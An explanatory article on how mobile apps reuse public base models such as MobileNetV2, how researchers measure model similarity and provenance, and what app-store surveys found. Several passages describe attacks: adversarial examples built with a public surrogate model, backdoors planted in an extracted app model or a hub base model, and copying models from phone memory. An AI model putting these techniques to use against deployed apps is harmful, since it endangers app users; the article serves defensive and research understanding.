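# Shared base models in mobile apps: reuse, similarity and inherited security weaknesses

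## How a public model ends up inside a mobile app

Many mobile apps contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An app that identifies plants from photographs uses one. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from a *base model* (also called a pre-trained model), which someone else has trained on a large general dataset and offers for reuse. They download it from a *model hub*, a public collection such as TensorFlow Hub or Hugging Face. Any model they make by copying, retraining, compressing or converting the base model is a *descendant* of it.

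Two apps that seem unrelated, such as a skin-lesion checker and a traffic-sign reader, can therefore contain descendants of the same base model. A weakness in this *shared ancestor* may appear in both. Shared code libraries pose a similar problem, but apps that use the same version of a library normally contain the same code. A descendant model may keep all, most or hardly any of its ancestor's parameters, depending on what the developer did between download and release.

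MobileNetV2, an image model from Google, is a good example of how a public model can end up inside a mobile app. A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, shows how to turn MobileNetV2 into a model that tells cats from dogs, and it includes enough output to check what each step does.

### Layers and weights

MobileNetV2 is a neural network, a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does some arithmetic on them and passes the results to the next. The *weights* are the numbers a layer keeps for this arithmetic. In the simplest common kind, a dense layer, the output is *y = Wx + b*, where *x* is the list of inputs, *W* a grid of multipliers and *b* a list of constants. A dense layer with four inputs and three outputs has 12 multipliers and 3 constants, so 15 weights. To train the network, developers show it examples, measure how wrong its answers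 are, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The *gradient* gives this direction, and attackers want it too, as discussed below.

Google trained MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, a research collection of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, such as jackfruit and syringe. The first few layers respond to simple features that occur in almost any picture. Later layers respond to features more specific to the training images, and the last layer sorts the result into the 1,000 categories. Someone who wants to sort cats from dogs can reuse every layer except the last.

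### Three ways to reuse a model

In unchanged use, a developer puts a public model into an app without modifying it. According to Google's *LiteRT overview*, the simplest approach is to take a model from Kaggle or Hugging Face that is already in the phone format. Google also supplies a ready-made MobileNetV2 file for developers to try out in an app. An app that uses this file has the same weights and 1,000 categories as the public model.

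A public model needs some further training before it can recognise an app's own categories. In the TensorFlow tutorial, the developer removes the final layer, which leaves 154 layers. These turn a colour photo of 160 by 160 pixels into a 5-by-5 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, and averaging over the grid gives 1,280 numbers per photo. The developer adds a new final layer, which has one weight for each of these numbers plus one constant, 1,281 values in all, and produces a single score for cat or dog. The developer then *freezes* the 154 old layers, so that training doesn't change their weights, and trains the new layer on 2,000 labelled photos. After ten passes through the photos, the model correctly classifies about 96% of pictures outside the training set.

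This is *feature extraction*, in which every layer of the base model stays frozen and only a new final classifier is trained. The tutorial's file of base weights is 9.4 megabytes. At four bytes per weight, that is a little over two million weights, compared with 1,281 new ones. Anyone can download more than 99.9% of the weights in the cat-and-dog model.

*Fine-tuning* goes further and retrains some or all of the old layers together with the new classifier. The tutorial unfreezes the top 54 of the 154 layers and trains for another ten passes, with steps a tenth of the earlier size. It reports nearly 98% accuracy after fine-tuning. In the printed log, accuracy rises only from 97.5% at the end of the first stage to 98.5% at the end of the second, a difference of eight photos in a validation set of about 800. Cats and dogs are close to what MobileNetV2 saw in its first training, so the frozen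 layers already worked almost as well without retraining.

*Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), the official guide of the Keras library, advises developers to train the new layer first, with everything else frozen, and to unfreeze the other layers only afterward. A new layer starts with random weights, and its early errors would cause large, damaging changes to the old layers. When developers unfreeze the whole network, the guide recommends a very low learning rate (the size of each step) so that the old weights adapt gradually. A fully fine-tuned model can therefore remain close to the original even if every weight has changed.

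In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) distinguish feature extraction from fine-tuning by the number of frozen layers, *F*. If the base model has *N* layers and the descendant copies the first *N* − 1, then *F* = *N* − 1 in feature extraction, while *F* is smaller in fine-tuning. The two methods therefore differ only in degree, and a developer can freeze any number of the copied layers.

How much of the base model to retrain is partly a matter of taste, since the standard advice is inconsistent. Huang and Chen and the TensorFlow tutorial both recommend fine-tuning when the new dataset is large, but Huang and Chen recommend it for a task that differs from the original one, while the tutorial recommends it for a dataset very similar to the original one. A small developer with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled pictures therefore has good reason to leave most of the base model frozen.

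### Why developers do not start from nothing

Data is the first obstacle. Image classifiers have millions of weights, and TensorFlow's *Retraining an Image Classifier* notes that training them from scratch takes a lot of labelled images and computing power. Two thousand pet photos would be far too few to train a network to detect edges, fur and ears, but they are enough to train the 1,281 weights that combine existing features to identify a dog.

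Phones add limits of their own, which Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on mobile models, sets out from experience. Users have to download the model, and a very large one puts them off. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory may let an app use only about 2 of them reliably, and the operating system kills apps that take too much. The same model may have to run on several kinds of processor. Fitting a model into all this sometimes means designing a new, phone-friendly network and training it to imitate the large one. Someone who picks MobileNet from a hub gets a network small enough for a phone without doing any of that work, and this pushes developers towards the same few base models. (How many apps actually share one is a question for the surveys of app stores.)

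### From trained model to app package

The cat-and-dog model is now on the developer's computer, in the format of the library used to train it. Developers then take two more steps, usually together, to make it run well on a phone.

*Quantisation* stores the weights as lower-precision numbers. By default, according to Google, each weight is a 32-bit floating-point number. An 8-bit number takes a quarter of the space but has only 256 possible values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. According to Google's *Post-training quantization*, the basic 8-bit method makes a model four times smaller and two to three times faster on an ordinary processor, and 16-bit numbers halve its size, with little loss of accuracy. The 8-bit method would shrink MobileNetV2's 9.4 megabytes of weights to about 2.4. Google warns that developers still have to test the result, because this method does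 not retrain the weights to make up for rounding errors. Rounding also makes a copy's weights slightly different from the original's, even if nobody has retrained it.

*Conversion* rewrites the network as a compact file for a particular runtime, the software that runs the model on the phone. Google's runtime is LiteRT, formerly called TensorFlow Lite, or TFLite. Its files still end in .tflite, and much of the research on Android apps uses the older name. LiteRT accepts models from the training libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for on-device AI, lists its format alongside two other current ones, those of Apple's Core ML (.mlmodel) and the PyTorch project's runtime, ExecuTorch (.pte). LiteRT has a separate format, .litertlm, for generative models such as Google's Gemma family.

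The developer then puts the file in the app's assets folder on Android, or in the app bundle's resources on an iPhone, often with a text file that lists the category names. The app store delivers the whole package to every user. When somebody takes a picture, the app scales it to the size the model expects and passes it to the runtime. The runtime works through the model's layers and returns the scores, which engineers call *inference*, as opposed to training. The app then displays the answer.

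### Why the model runs on the phone, and who can reach it

Many apps send pictures to a model on a server. An *on-device model* runs on the phone itself, so a photograph of a suspicious mole can stay on the user's phone. The answer comes without a round trip over the network, even when the phone is offline. TensorFlow lists privacy, delay and connectivity among the main problems that LiteRT addresses, and Huang, Zheng and colleagues give the same three as advantages over cloud services.

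A developer who puts a model inside an app gives a copy to everyone who installs it, including attackers. An Android app package is an archive that people can unpack, and Huang and Chen describe how researchers recognise the model files inside by their names. The list of categories is often stored next to the model, so people can see what the model is for. Encrypting the file makes this harder, but the phone must decrypt the model to run it, and Huang, Zheng and colleagues list copying it from memory as one way to extract a model. A *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor whose memory the rest of the phone cannot read, is one attempt to prevent this copying.

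### A file that runs but does not train

Someone who has extracted a .tflite file from an app can run it on any picture and inspect its layers and weights, but training it further is harder. Training requires gradients, which the software computes by working backwards from the error in the output to the weights in each layer. A normal .tflite file contains only the forward calculation. Google's *LiteRT converter for TensorFlow models* describes LiteRT as primarily an inference framework, with training done in standard TensorFlow, often on more powerful machines. There is also no official way to convert a .tflite file back into a trainable model. Huang and Chen note that TensorFlow's old tool for this has been obsolete since version 1.9.

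A converted model typically offers only one function, inference, unless the developer adds others before conversion. Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT* describes how to add functions for training, saving and restoring weights, so that, for instance, a fashion app can get better at recognising shoes for a user who likes shoes. TensorFlow (2021) introduced the current version of this option in November of that year, replacing an earlier one that needed several model files.

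The mobile file's lack of training support is a weak security barrier. The file contains all the weights, and a patient engineer could rebuild a trainable network around them by hand, although Huang and Chen object that hand-written conversion rules soon go out of date and fail on custom operations. Huang, Zheng and colleagues list two later research projects that reconstruct gradients from on-device models. If the file is derived from a public base model, an attacker can instead download a trainable copy of that base model from the hub.

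### Two kinds of attack, and how much the attacker can see

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. If *f(x)* is the model's correct answer for a picture *x*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f(x + δ)* ≠ *f(x)*, without changing the model itself. For example, someone might alter the pixels of a mole photograph by amounts too small to notice, so that a skin app that had classified the mole as malignant now classifies it as harmless. The attacker can find such a change with the gradient, which is also used in training. In training, the gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the error. The same calculation, carried through to the pixels, shows how to change the picture to increase the error.

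A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe an attack on an app that recognises traffic signs. The attacker takes the model out of the app, alters it, puts it back, and later places a particular mark on a real sign. The altered app misreads the marked sign but reads every other sign correctly. An attacker could also plant the backdoor earlier, in a base model on a hub, and wait for developers to build on it.

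An attack's difficulty depends on what the attacker knows about the target. An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's structure and weights and can compute gradients. Anyone who downloads MobileNetV2 from a hub in trainable form has this access. An attacker with *black-box* access can only send inputs and see the outputs, as when an app's model runs on a company's server. Black-box attacks usually take many queries, and limiting queries makes them less effective.

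*Grey-box* access lies between white-box and black-box access. In the typical case, the attacker has a .tflite file from an unpacked app and can read its layers and weights but cannot directly compute gradients on them. If the file was derived from a public model, the attacker can use that model, or a retrained copy of it, as a *surrogate model*, computing gradients on it to make adversarial images and then trying those images on the app. To choose a good surrogate, the attacker first has to work out which public model the file came from by comparing its layers and weights with those of candidates on a model hub.

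## How the similarity of two models is measured

Both attackers and defenders need to trace an app's model back to its base model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *ModelDiff* that when a public model turns out to be flawed, somebody has to find the apps that rely on it and notify their developers. Researchers who count shared models in app stores also need a test of similarity, and their counts depend heavily on which one they choose. The strictest test matches two models only if their files are identical byte for byte. The loosest ignores the files' contents and compares how the two models respond to the same pictures.

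### Identical files and identical layers

A checksum is a short code computed from all the bytes in a file. Identical files have the same checksum, and changing a single weight produces a different one. In *Smart at what cost?* (2021), Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues computed MD5 checksums, a common kind, for models from popular Android apps and found that only about a fifth were unique. They included the weights as well as the model, because some formats keep the two in separate files.

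A match is close to proof of a common source. MobileNetV2 has over two million weights below its final layer, and two developers who trained it separately would almost certainly end up with different values. But the match doesn't show what that source was. Both developers may have downloaded the same file from a hub, or one may have copied it out of the other's app.

A checksum mismatch is much weaker evidence than a match, because related models can have different checksums. The tutorial's cat-and-dog model takes almost all its weights from MobileNetV2, but its new final layer changes the checksum. Quantisation also changes it.

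To detect partly retrained models, Almeida and colleagues also computed a checksum for each layer. Two models with the same base but different classifiers have matching checksums except in their final layers. After removing duplicates, they found that 4.2% of the models differed from another model in at most three layers. They also measured the share of weights that two models have in common. This is a sensible measure because layers vary greatly in size, and a match between two small layers is weak evidence that the models share a base.

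Per-layer checksums still match only when two layers are identical. If a developer fine-tunes the whole network, even with tiny weight updates, every layer that has weights gets a new checksum.

### Comparing the order of layers

*Structural similarity* compares only the layers and their order, ignoring the weights. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, write each model as a sequence with one entry per layer, made up of the layer's name, its shape and the type of number it uses. For example, the first layer of one MobileNetV1 file has the name "MobilenetV1/Conv2d_0/Relu6", the shape 1 × 112 × 112 × 32 and the type uint8, which means 8-bit whole numbers. Two entries match only if all three parts are the same.

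The researchers then look for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of entries that appears in both models in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this list has *c* entries and the two models have *m* and *n* layers, the score is

similarity = 2*c* / (*m* + *n*)

Identical sequences score 1, and sequences with no entry in common score 0.

A year later, Huang and Chen used a different formula. It relies on the Levenshtein distance *d*, the smallest number of edits that turns one sequence into the other, where each edit adds, deletes or replaces one entry:

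similarity = (*m* + *n* − *d*) / (*m* + *n*)

They chose this distance because developers often add layers to a base model, so the two sequences have different lengths. The older formula copes with that equally well, as a small example shows. Suppose a base model has 10 layers and a developer changes it in one of these ways, always using new layers that match nothing in the original:

| Change to the 10-layer model | Formula of Huang and colleagues | Formula of Huang and Chen, as printed |
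|---|---|---|
| Add one layer at the end | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Replace two layers | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Replace four layers | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Replace all ten layers | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row describes two 10-layer models with no layers in common. Their longest common subsequence is empty, so the first formula gives 0. Ten replacements turn one model into the other, so the second formula gives (20 − 10) / 20 = 0.5.

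The gap comes entirely from how each formula counts a replacement. If the only permitted edits were additions and deletions, the distance between two sequences would be *m* + *n* − 2*c*, and putting this into the second formula gives the first. The first formula therefore counts a replacement as two edits, a deletion and an addition, while the Levenshtein distance normally counts it as one, though some programs count it as two. Huang and Chen name the distance but don't say how they count a replacement. The 0.5 holds for the usual definition, but if their program counted a replacement as two edits, their scores would agree with the older ones. They also give the range of the score as 0 to 1, although under the usual definition two models of equal length can never score below 0.5.

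This difference affects any comparison of the two papers' counts of similar models, because both papers treat two models as structurally similar at a score of 80% or more. That threshold lets up to a fifth of the layers differ under the first formula and up to two fifths under the second. Huang and colleagues count 66 layers in MobileNetV1, so a developer could replace 13 of them and still meet the threshold under the first formula, or 26 under the second.

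Huang and Chen took the 80% threshold from a pilot study that compared fine-tuned models from real apps with their known base models. This is a reasonable way to learn how high related models score. They would also have needed pairs of unrelated models to learn how often the threshold wrongly counts such pairs as related.

Unrelated models can have a high structural similarity, because popular architectures are public and anyone can train one from scratch. If two companies each train MobileNetV2 from scratch on their own pictures, with the same tools and input size, their models can have a structural similarity of 100% without sharing any trained weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) mentions three well-known image models, DINO, MAE and CLIP, that all use the ViT-B architecture but are unrelated.

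The score can also be too low. A convolutional network such as MobileNet can take images of a different size with the same weights. A developer who reduces the input from 224 to 160 pixels therefore changes the shape in most entries, including the first, which goes from 112 × 112 to 80 × 80. Renaming the layers also lowers the score. So does quantisation, because an entry with the type uint8 can't match one with the type float32. If the type changes in every layer, the first formula gives 0 for a model and its quantised copy.

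### Comparing the weights layer by layer

Both papers use the same formula for *parametric similarity*. They apply it only to pairs that have passed the structural threshold. For each position in the sequence, they subtract one model's weights from the other's and record whether the result is zero. If *r* is the length of the longest unbroken run of identical layers and *N* is the number of layers compared, the score is

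similarity = *r* / *N*

Huang and Chen illustrate this with a model they made by following TensorFlow's tutorial. The pre-trained MobileNetV2 has 156 layers with its classifier and 154 without it. They froze all 154 and trained a new classifier, so the similarity score is 154 / 156, or 98.72%.

Measuring an unbroken run works well when developers freeze the early layers and retrain the later ones, because the length of the run is then the number of frozen layers. Huang and Chen take a score close to 1 as a sign of feature extraction and a lower score as a sign of fine-tuning. The second stage of the TensorFlow tutorial retrains the last 54 of the 154 layers and leaves the first 100 unchanged, so the score falls to about 0.64.

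The formula works badly when the changes are elsewhere in the model. Suppose a developer follows the feature-extraction recipe but also retrains layer 40. The longest run of identical layers is then the 114 from 41 to 154, and the score is 73%. Retraining layer 78 instead leaves a longest run of 77 layers and a score of 49%, even though 153 of the 156 layers are identical to those of the base model. Adding a layer at the front, for instance to rescale the colours, could lower the score further, because the subtraction compares layers in the same position and the new layer shifts all the others by one.

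Full fine-tuning can reduce the score to zero even if the weights barely change, because a difference of 0.0001 counts as a mismatch just like a difference of 10. Rounding the weights to 8 bits has the same effect if they are compared with the 32-bit original.

Scores from real apps also vary widely. Huang and colleagues list ten app models that they traced to MobileNet, with similarities from about 30% to 98%. One of these models sorts pictures into the ImageNet categories and has the same file name as Google's ready-made 8-bit MobileNetV1. It looks like an unchanged copy, yet its listed similarity is 48%. They don't explain why, but they may have compared it with a different release of the same network or with a copy at a different precision.

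A high parametric score is strong evidence that two models share an ancestor, because long runs of identical weights don't arise by chance. Models with a low score may still share one.

### Measuring how far the weights have moved

A yes-or-no comparison of two sets of weights discards useful information about how much they differ. For example, a layer might have three weights, 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10. After gentle fine-tuning they might be 0.51, −0.21 and 0.10, while the same layer in an unrelated model might hold −0.30, 0.40 and 0.25. Neither layer is identical to the original, so the parametric score is zero for both. But the ordinary geometric distance from the original (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is about 0.014 for the fine-tuned layer and 1.01 for the unrelated one.

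Horwitz and colleagues build their method on this distance. They compute it for each layer and take the average over all *L* layers:

distance(*u*, *v*) = (1/*L*) × Σ ‖*u*ₗ − *v*ₗ‖

Here *u*ₗ and *v*ₗ are the weights of layer *l* in the two models. If a developer has added a new classifier, the researchers leave it out and compare the layers both models have. They tested the measure on a family of 21 models, in which they had fine-tuned some models from a common base and others from those. The distance between two models' weights correlated at 0.99 with the number of fine-tuning steps between them in the family tree.

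Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models is the parent. For this, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a statistic that grows when a few weights lie far from all the others. They found that such outliers became more common during a model's first, general training and less common during fine-tuning for a narrow task. They tentatively suggest that a large and varied dataset pushes the weights towards more diverse values, which a narrow task doesn't need. If one model was fine-tuned from the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. If the child came from further general training, the parent is probably the one with the lower kurtosis, so someone has to specify which kind of training took place.

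To reconstruct a family tree, the program first sorts the models into families by distance. Within each family, it scores every possible parent–child link by its distance, plus a penalty if the kurtosis indicates that the link runs in the opposite direction. It then finds the tree with the lowest total score that connects all the models.

The main tests used four collections of 105 models. Each collection had five families of 21, and each family descended from a different public image model. All 105 models in a collection had the same architecture, so structural similarity couldn't have been used to sort them. The program put every model in the right family. This is good evidence that distances between weights can distinguish models with a common ancestor from models that only share an architecture. However, the researchers had given the program the number of families, which someone analyzing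 models from an app store wouldn't know.

Identifying individual links was harder, because a link counted as correct only if it connected the right pair of models in the right direction. When every model was fully fine-tuned, the accuracy was 94%, and the errors were links in the wrong direction. The accuracy was 96% and 100% for two collections that used LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small correction for each layer. For a collection that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning, the accuracy is 90% in the text but 83% for the whole collection in the results table. The method made no errors on a separate family of 21 models based on ResNet50, a convolutional network. On five real releases of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got all but one of the links right.

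In one of the smaller tests, Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model three times with identical settings but different random starting points. The three resulting models were farther from one another than from the base model. If two app developers follow the same tutorial, their models' common origin may therefore be easier to see by comparing each model with the base model than by comparing the two with each other.

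The method also worked on compressed models. Pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, reduced accuracy by 4% when it removed 90% of the weights. Quantising half of the models reduced it by less than 1%. Models made by merging the weights of two existing models remain largely untested.

### Comparing reactions to chosen pictures

All these tests need the models' weights or at least a list of their layers. Li and colleagues designed ModelDiff for cases where the suspect model is on a server, or where the two models do different tasks with different categories. A flower recogniser and a dog recogniser never give the same answer, so comparing their answers directly is useless. ModelDiff instead measures how much each model's output changes when a picture changes.

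The method starts with ordinary pictures and makes an altered version of each, with changes chosen to shift the base model's output as much as possible. Each model then processes both versions, and the method records the distance between the two outputs. The list of these distances is the model's *decision distance vector*. Its length depends only on the number of picture pairs, so the method can compare any two models that accept the same input. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the distances in one are proportional to those in the other.

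Suppose three picture pairs give a base model the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), meaning that the first and third changes disturb it strongly and the second barely does. A flower recogniser with the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.6) is sensitive to the same changes, and the cosine similarity between its vector and the base model's is 0.99. For a model with the vector (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), which is sensitive mainly to the second change, the similarity to the base model is 0.24.

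The method depends on the altered pictures, which are adversarial examples for the base model. Any decent classifier treats two photographs of cats as alike and a cat and a dog as different, whoever trained it, but its mistakes on slightly altered pictures are more specific to it. Li and colleagues got their best results from pairs of normal and altered pictures, and worse results from either kind alone. The starting pictures didn't have to come from the suspect model's subject area, though random noise worked poorly.

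To test ModelDiff, the researchers built 114 models from two architectures, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. They transferred the public versions to flower and dog recognition, then pruned, quantised or otherwise copied the resulting models. They also trained 28 lookalike models without the public weights. The models formed 144 pairs in which one descended from the other. A method passed on a pair if it scored that pair higher than all 71 comparison pairs, in which an unrelated model replaced one of the two.

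The table shows how often ModelDiff and three simpler methods passed. Of the simpler methods, the first counts identical layers, the second compares the output of the last convolutional layer, and the third compares the categories that the models assign to altered pictures. A dash means the method couldn't compare the pair.

| How the descendant was made | Identical layers | Internal output | Categories | ModelDiff |
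|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last 10% or 50% of layers | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Retraining all layers | 0% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Pruning 20% or 50% of weights | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning 80% of weights | 0% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Quantisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transfer to a new task, then quantisation | 66.7% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Transfer to a new task, then pruning | 0% | 100% | – | 100% |
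| Distillation, same architecture | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Transfer to a new task, then distillation | 0% | 50% | – | 100% |
| Stealing, different architecture | – | – | 0% | 0% |

In distillation, a developer trains a second model to imitate the first one's internal features and outputs. In stealing, an attacker trains a model of a different design using only the first model's outputs. ModelDiff was wrong on all 12 pairs that involved a stolen model and correct on the other 132, for an overall accuracy of 91.7%.

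Comparing identical layers worked on quantised copies even though rounding changes weights. A copy only had to score higher than unrelated models to pass, so a few layers that the quantisation tool did not change would have been enough. The 66.7% for transferred and quantised models is 8 out of 12. Four of the 12 came from models in which the developer had retrained every layer, and these are probably the four that failed.

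Li and colleagues report a similar overall figure, 90.9%, for the comparison of internal outputs, but this excludes the 12 stolen models, which that method couldn't handle. On the remaining 132 pairs, ModelDiff was right every time, while the internal comparison was right 120 times and failed only on distilled models. The two methods did equally well on ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation. Someone who already has an app's model file therefore gains little from treating it as a black box.

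ModelDiff has no equivalent of the 80% threshold, because typical scores vary from one kind of model to another. Li and colleagues suggest collecting or training several models that resemble the base model but don't descend from it, and using the highest score among them as the cut-off. This guards against false matches, but the investigator has to repeat the work for each base model. ModelDiff also doesn't show which of the two models is the parent.

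The results in the table are for cases with full access to one of the two models, such as a public base model. If both are closed, the program searches for useful pictures by altering pixels at random and keeping the changes that help. After one to three hours of searching, it was right in 70% to 80% of cases. Searching longer made the results worse because the altered pictures began to affect unrelated models too.

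Researchers still don't agree on what a similarity score should measure. In 2021, Li and colleagues defined their score as an estimate of how likely one model is to have been built on another. *An In-Depth Study on Deep Learning Model Cloning*, a 2026 conference paper, claims to give the first definition of model cloning.

### Provenance tests for language models

Some phone models now produce text instead of categories, and similar tests exist for them. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the outputs of two language models and tests statistically whether they are more alike than those of unrelated models. The unrelated models provide a baseline, as the lookalikes do in ModelDiff, because any two competent language models will agree on a great deal.

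On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the pairs that the test flagged as related really were related (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of all related pairs (its recall). Precision would be lower in a collection where few pairs are related, because there would be more unrelated pairs to produce false matches. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, a range that includes models small enough for a phone.

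*Stemma* (2026) sets out a similar problem with explicit assumptions. The tester can read the base model's scores for every possible next piece of text, but sees only the text that the suspect model produces. Two models count as related only if they are identical or one derives from the other. Similar architecture, training or performance isn't enough. The company running the suspect model may know how the test works in general but not which questions the tester will ask. A company that knew the questions could give those answers special treatment.

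### Which tests work on phone files

Converting a model to a phone format changes it in ways unrelated to which base model it came from. The MobileNetV1 entry quoted earlier, with "Conv2d_0" and "Relu6" in one name, shows a convolution and the step after it merged into a single layer. A trainable copy of the same network may list them separately, so the two layer sequences don't match. Comparing two phone files, preferably at the same precision, avoids this problem. Two 8-bit files made from the same base model can have identical frozen layers if the converter rounded both in the same way.

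When only a 32-bit version of the base model is available, an investigator can convert the 8-bit weights back into approximate decimals. Quantisation usually scales and shifts each layer's weights to fit the 8-bit range, and Li and colleagues describe how the runtime uses the same scale and shift to reverse this. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, the 256 available values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004. Rounding therefore prevents an exact match but has little effect on the distance between two sets of weights. This is consistent with the small loss of accuracy that Horwitz and colleagues saw after quantisation, although none of their main test models came from a phone app. An investigator would also have to match up any merged layers before comparing the weights.

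Behavioural tests avoid these problems, because a phone's model file can always be run on a picture. They may also be the only option when a developer has encrypted the model. But ModelDiff needs each picture's score for every category, and many apps display only the most likely category.

To test ModelDiff on real apps, Li and colleagues searched 20,000 popular Android apps and found 149 with at least one TFLite model. ModelDiff can't compare models with different input shapes, so they kept only the 35 models whose input had the same shape as that of a public MobileNetV2. They consider this limitation minor, since models with different input shapes are unlikely to descend from one another. But developers can change a convolutional network's input size and keep its weights, so the filter may have removed some real descendants.

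ModelDiff processed all 35 files. Nobody knew which of them came from the public MobileNetV2, so the researchers checked whether models with "MobileNet" in their file names had similar vectors, and found that they did. But a file name only suggests the architecture, and a developer who trained a MobileNet from scratch could use the same name. The laboratory benchmark, which includes retrained lookalikes, is much better evidence that ModelDiff can recognise a shared ancestor.

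## Surveys of app stores: how many apps share models

Most apps contain no model. Li and colleagues found a TFLite file in fewer than 1% of even popular Android apps. Measuring how often apps share a model therefore requires an automated search of tens of thousands of apps. Researchers have done this several times, and their figures for sharing range from 9% to 88%, mainly because they counted different things.

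### Which apps the researchers collected

In *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) collected the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in total, in June 2018 and again in September. In those three months, the number of apps that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rose from 166 to 211. Those 211 apps made up only 1.3% of the September sample but 11.9% of its downloads.

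Almeida and colleagues used almost the same method for snapshots taken in February 2020 and April 2021. They extracted 1,666 models from 342 of the 16,653 apps in the second snapshot, about twice as many models as in the first.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, also looked at Chinese stores. They found on-device models in 1.4% of 12,711 trending and new apps from Google Play, 7.3% of 2,192 recently updated apps from Tencent My App and 3.6% of 31,850 apps from 360 Mobile Assistant. Since 77% of the apps with models came from 360, the survey's totals mostly reflect that store.

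Huang and colleagues crawled 62,822 Google Play apps in image-related categories, such as photography and shopping, and looked only for TFLite models. A year later, Huang and Chen did much the same with 63,112 apps.

| Survey | Date | Apps searched | Apps with models | Models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | September 2018 | 16,500 | 71 (of 211 that used deep learning) | 176 |
| Sun and colleagues | published 2020 | 46,753 | 1,468 | 6,522 |
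| Almeida and colleagues | April 2021 | 16,653 | 342 | 1,666 |
| Huang and colleagues | published 2021 | 62,822 | 101 | 267 |
| Huang and Chen | published 2022 | 63,112 | 394 | 1,345 |

Almeida and colleagues found models in 2.1% of apps, but Huang and colleagues found them in only 0.16%. The choice of apps probably explains much of the difference. Almeida and colleagues studied the most popular 0.6% of the store, while Huang and colleagues included much less popular apps, which are less likely to contain models. In the 2018 sample, the median app with deep learning had 5 million downloads, compared with 100,000 for the median app without it. Almeida and colleagues also searched for many file formats, while Huang and colleagues searched for one.

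### Finding the model files

Once the researchers have unpacked an app, they look for two things, a library that can run models and the model files themselves.

Libraries are fairly easy to recognise because their compiled code contains characteristic text. Xu and colleagues noticed that TensorFlow's library always includes the name "TF_AllocateTensor". They searched for signs of 16 such frameworks, and for general words such as "convolution" to catch home-made ones, then checked the matches by hand.

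Model files are harder to find, because developers can name them anything. Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps with models by hand and found that 24 followed no clear naming convention. Some used uninformative extensions such as .bin or .dat. In their Google Play sample, .bin was the most common extension, with 318 files, and .tflite came fourth, with 83. Sun and colleagues therefore also checked folder names, so that a file with an odd name in a folder called "models" would still count. To reduce false alarms, they excluded files of 8 kilobytes or less and files whose extensions made them unlikely to be models, such as pictures.

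A file whose name suggests a model may not be one. Almeida and colleagues compared files with a list of 69 formats, then looked inside each candidate for a marker its format requires, such as the letters "TFL3" in a TFLite file. Huang and colleagues loaded every candidate, ran it on random data and discarded those that failed.

Even a careful search misses some apps that use machine learning. Sun and colleagues tested their program on 219 apps with machine learning and 219 without. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 apps, all using less common frameworks. They report a miss rate of 6.8%, which is 30 out of all 438 apps, but the program missed 13.7% of the 219 apps it should have found.

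### Models that the search misses

The biggest gap is between apps that can run a model and apps whose model the researchers could get. Xu and colleagues extracted models from only 71 of their 211 deep-learning apps. They suggest that the other apps hide or protect their models, or download them after installation. Of the 176 models they did extract, they could analyse the structure of 98. The rest were encrypted or in formats that only the framework's owner can read. (Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, a review of attacks and defences, give the number of extracted models as 211, but this is the number of apps.)

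Downloaded models are difficult to count because an app can fetch one with a few lines of code, and running tens of thousands of apps to watch what they download is impractical. Sun and colleagues instead counted apps that contain a machine-learning library but no model, and found 109. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out apps that ship one model and download another, and it may include apps that never use the library.

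Google Play can also deliver files separately from the main package, such as a larger model for newer phones. Almeida and colleagues downloaded all these files and found no models in them. They repeated the download while posing as a phone three Android generations older, and saw no sign that developers gave it different models. Any models that apps download separately therefore probably come from elsewhere, such as the developers' own servers, which this survey did not cover.

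### Encrypted models

Xu and colleagues checked 120 models from mobile apps for two kinds of protection. They counted a model as encrypted if its framework could not read it, a definition that also covers unencrypted files in a custom format. They counted a model as *obfuscated* if the developer had removed meaningful text such as layer names. Of the 120 models, 23 were encrypted, another 24 were only obfuscated, and the remaining 73 (61%) had neither protection. The sample included only models that the researchers could extract, so the share of protected models among all apps was probably higher.

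Sun and colleagues point out that obfuscation doesn't stop anyone from running a model, and they don't count it as protection. But it can make a model's origin harder to detect in a survey, since the structural scores in both Huang papers depend on layer names.

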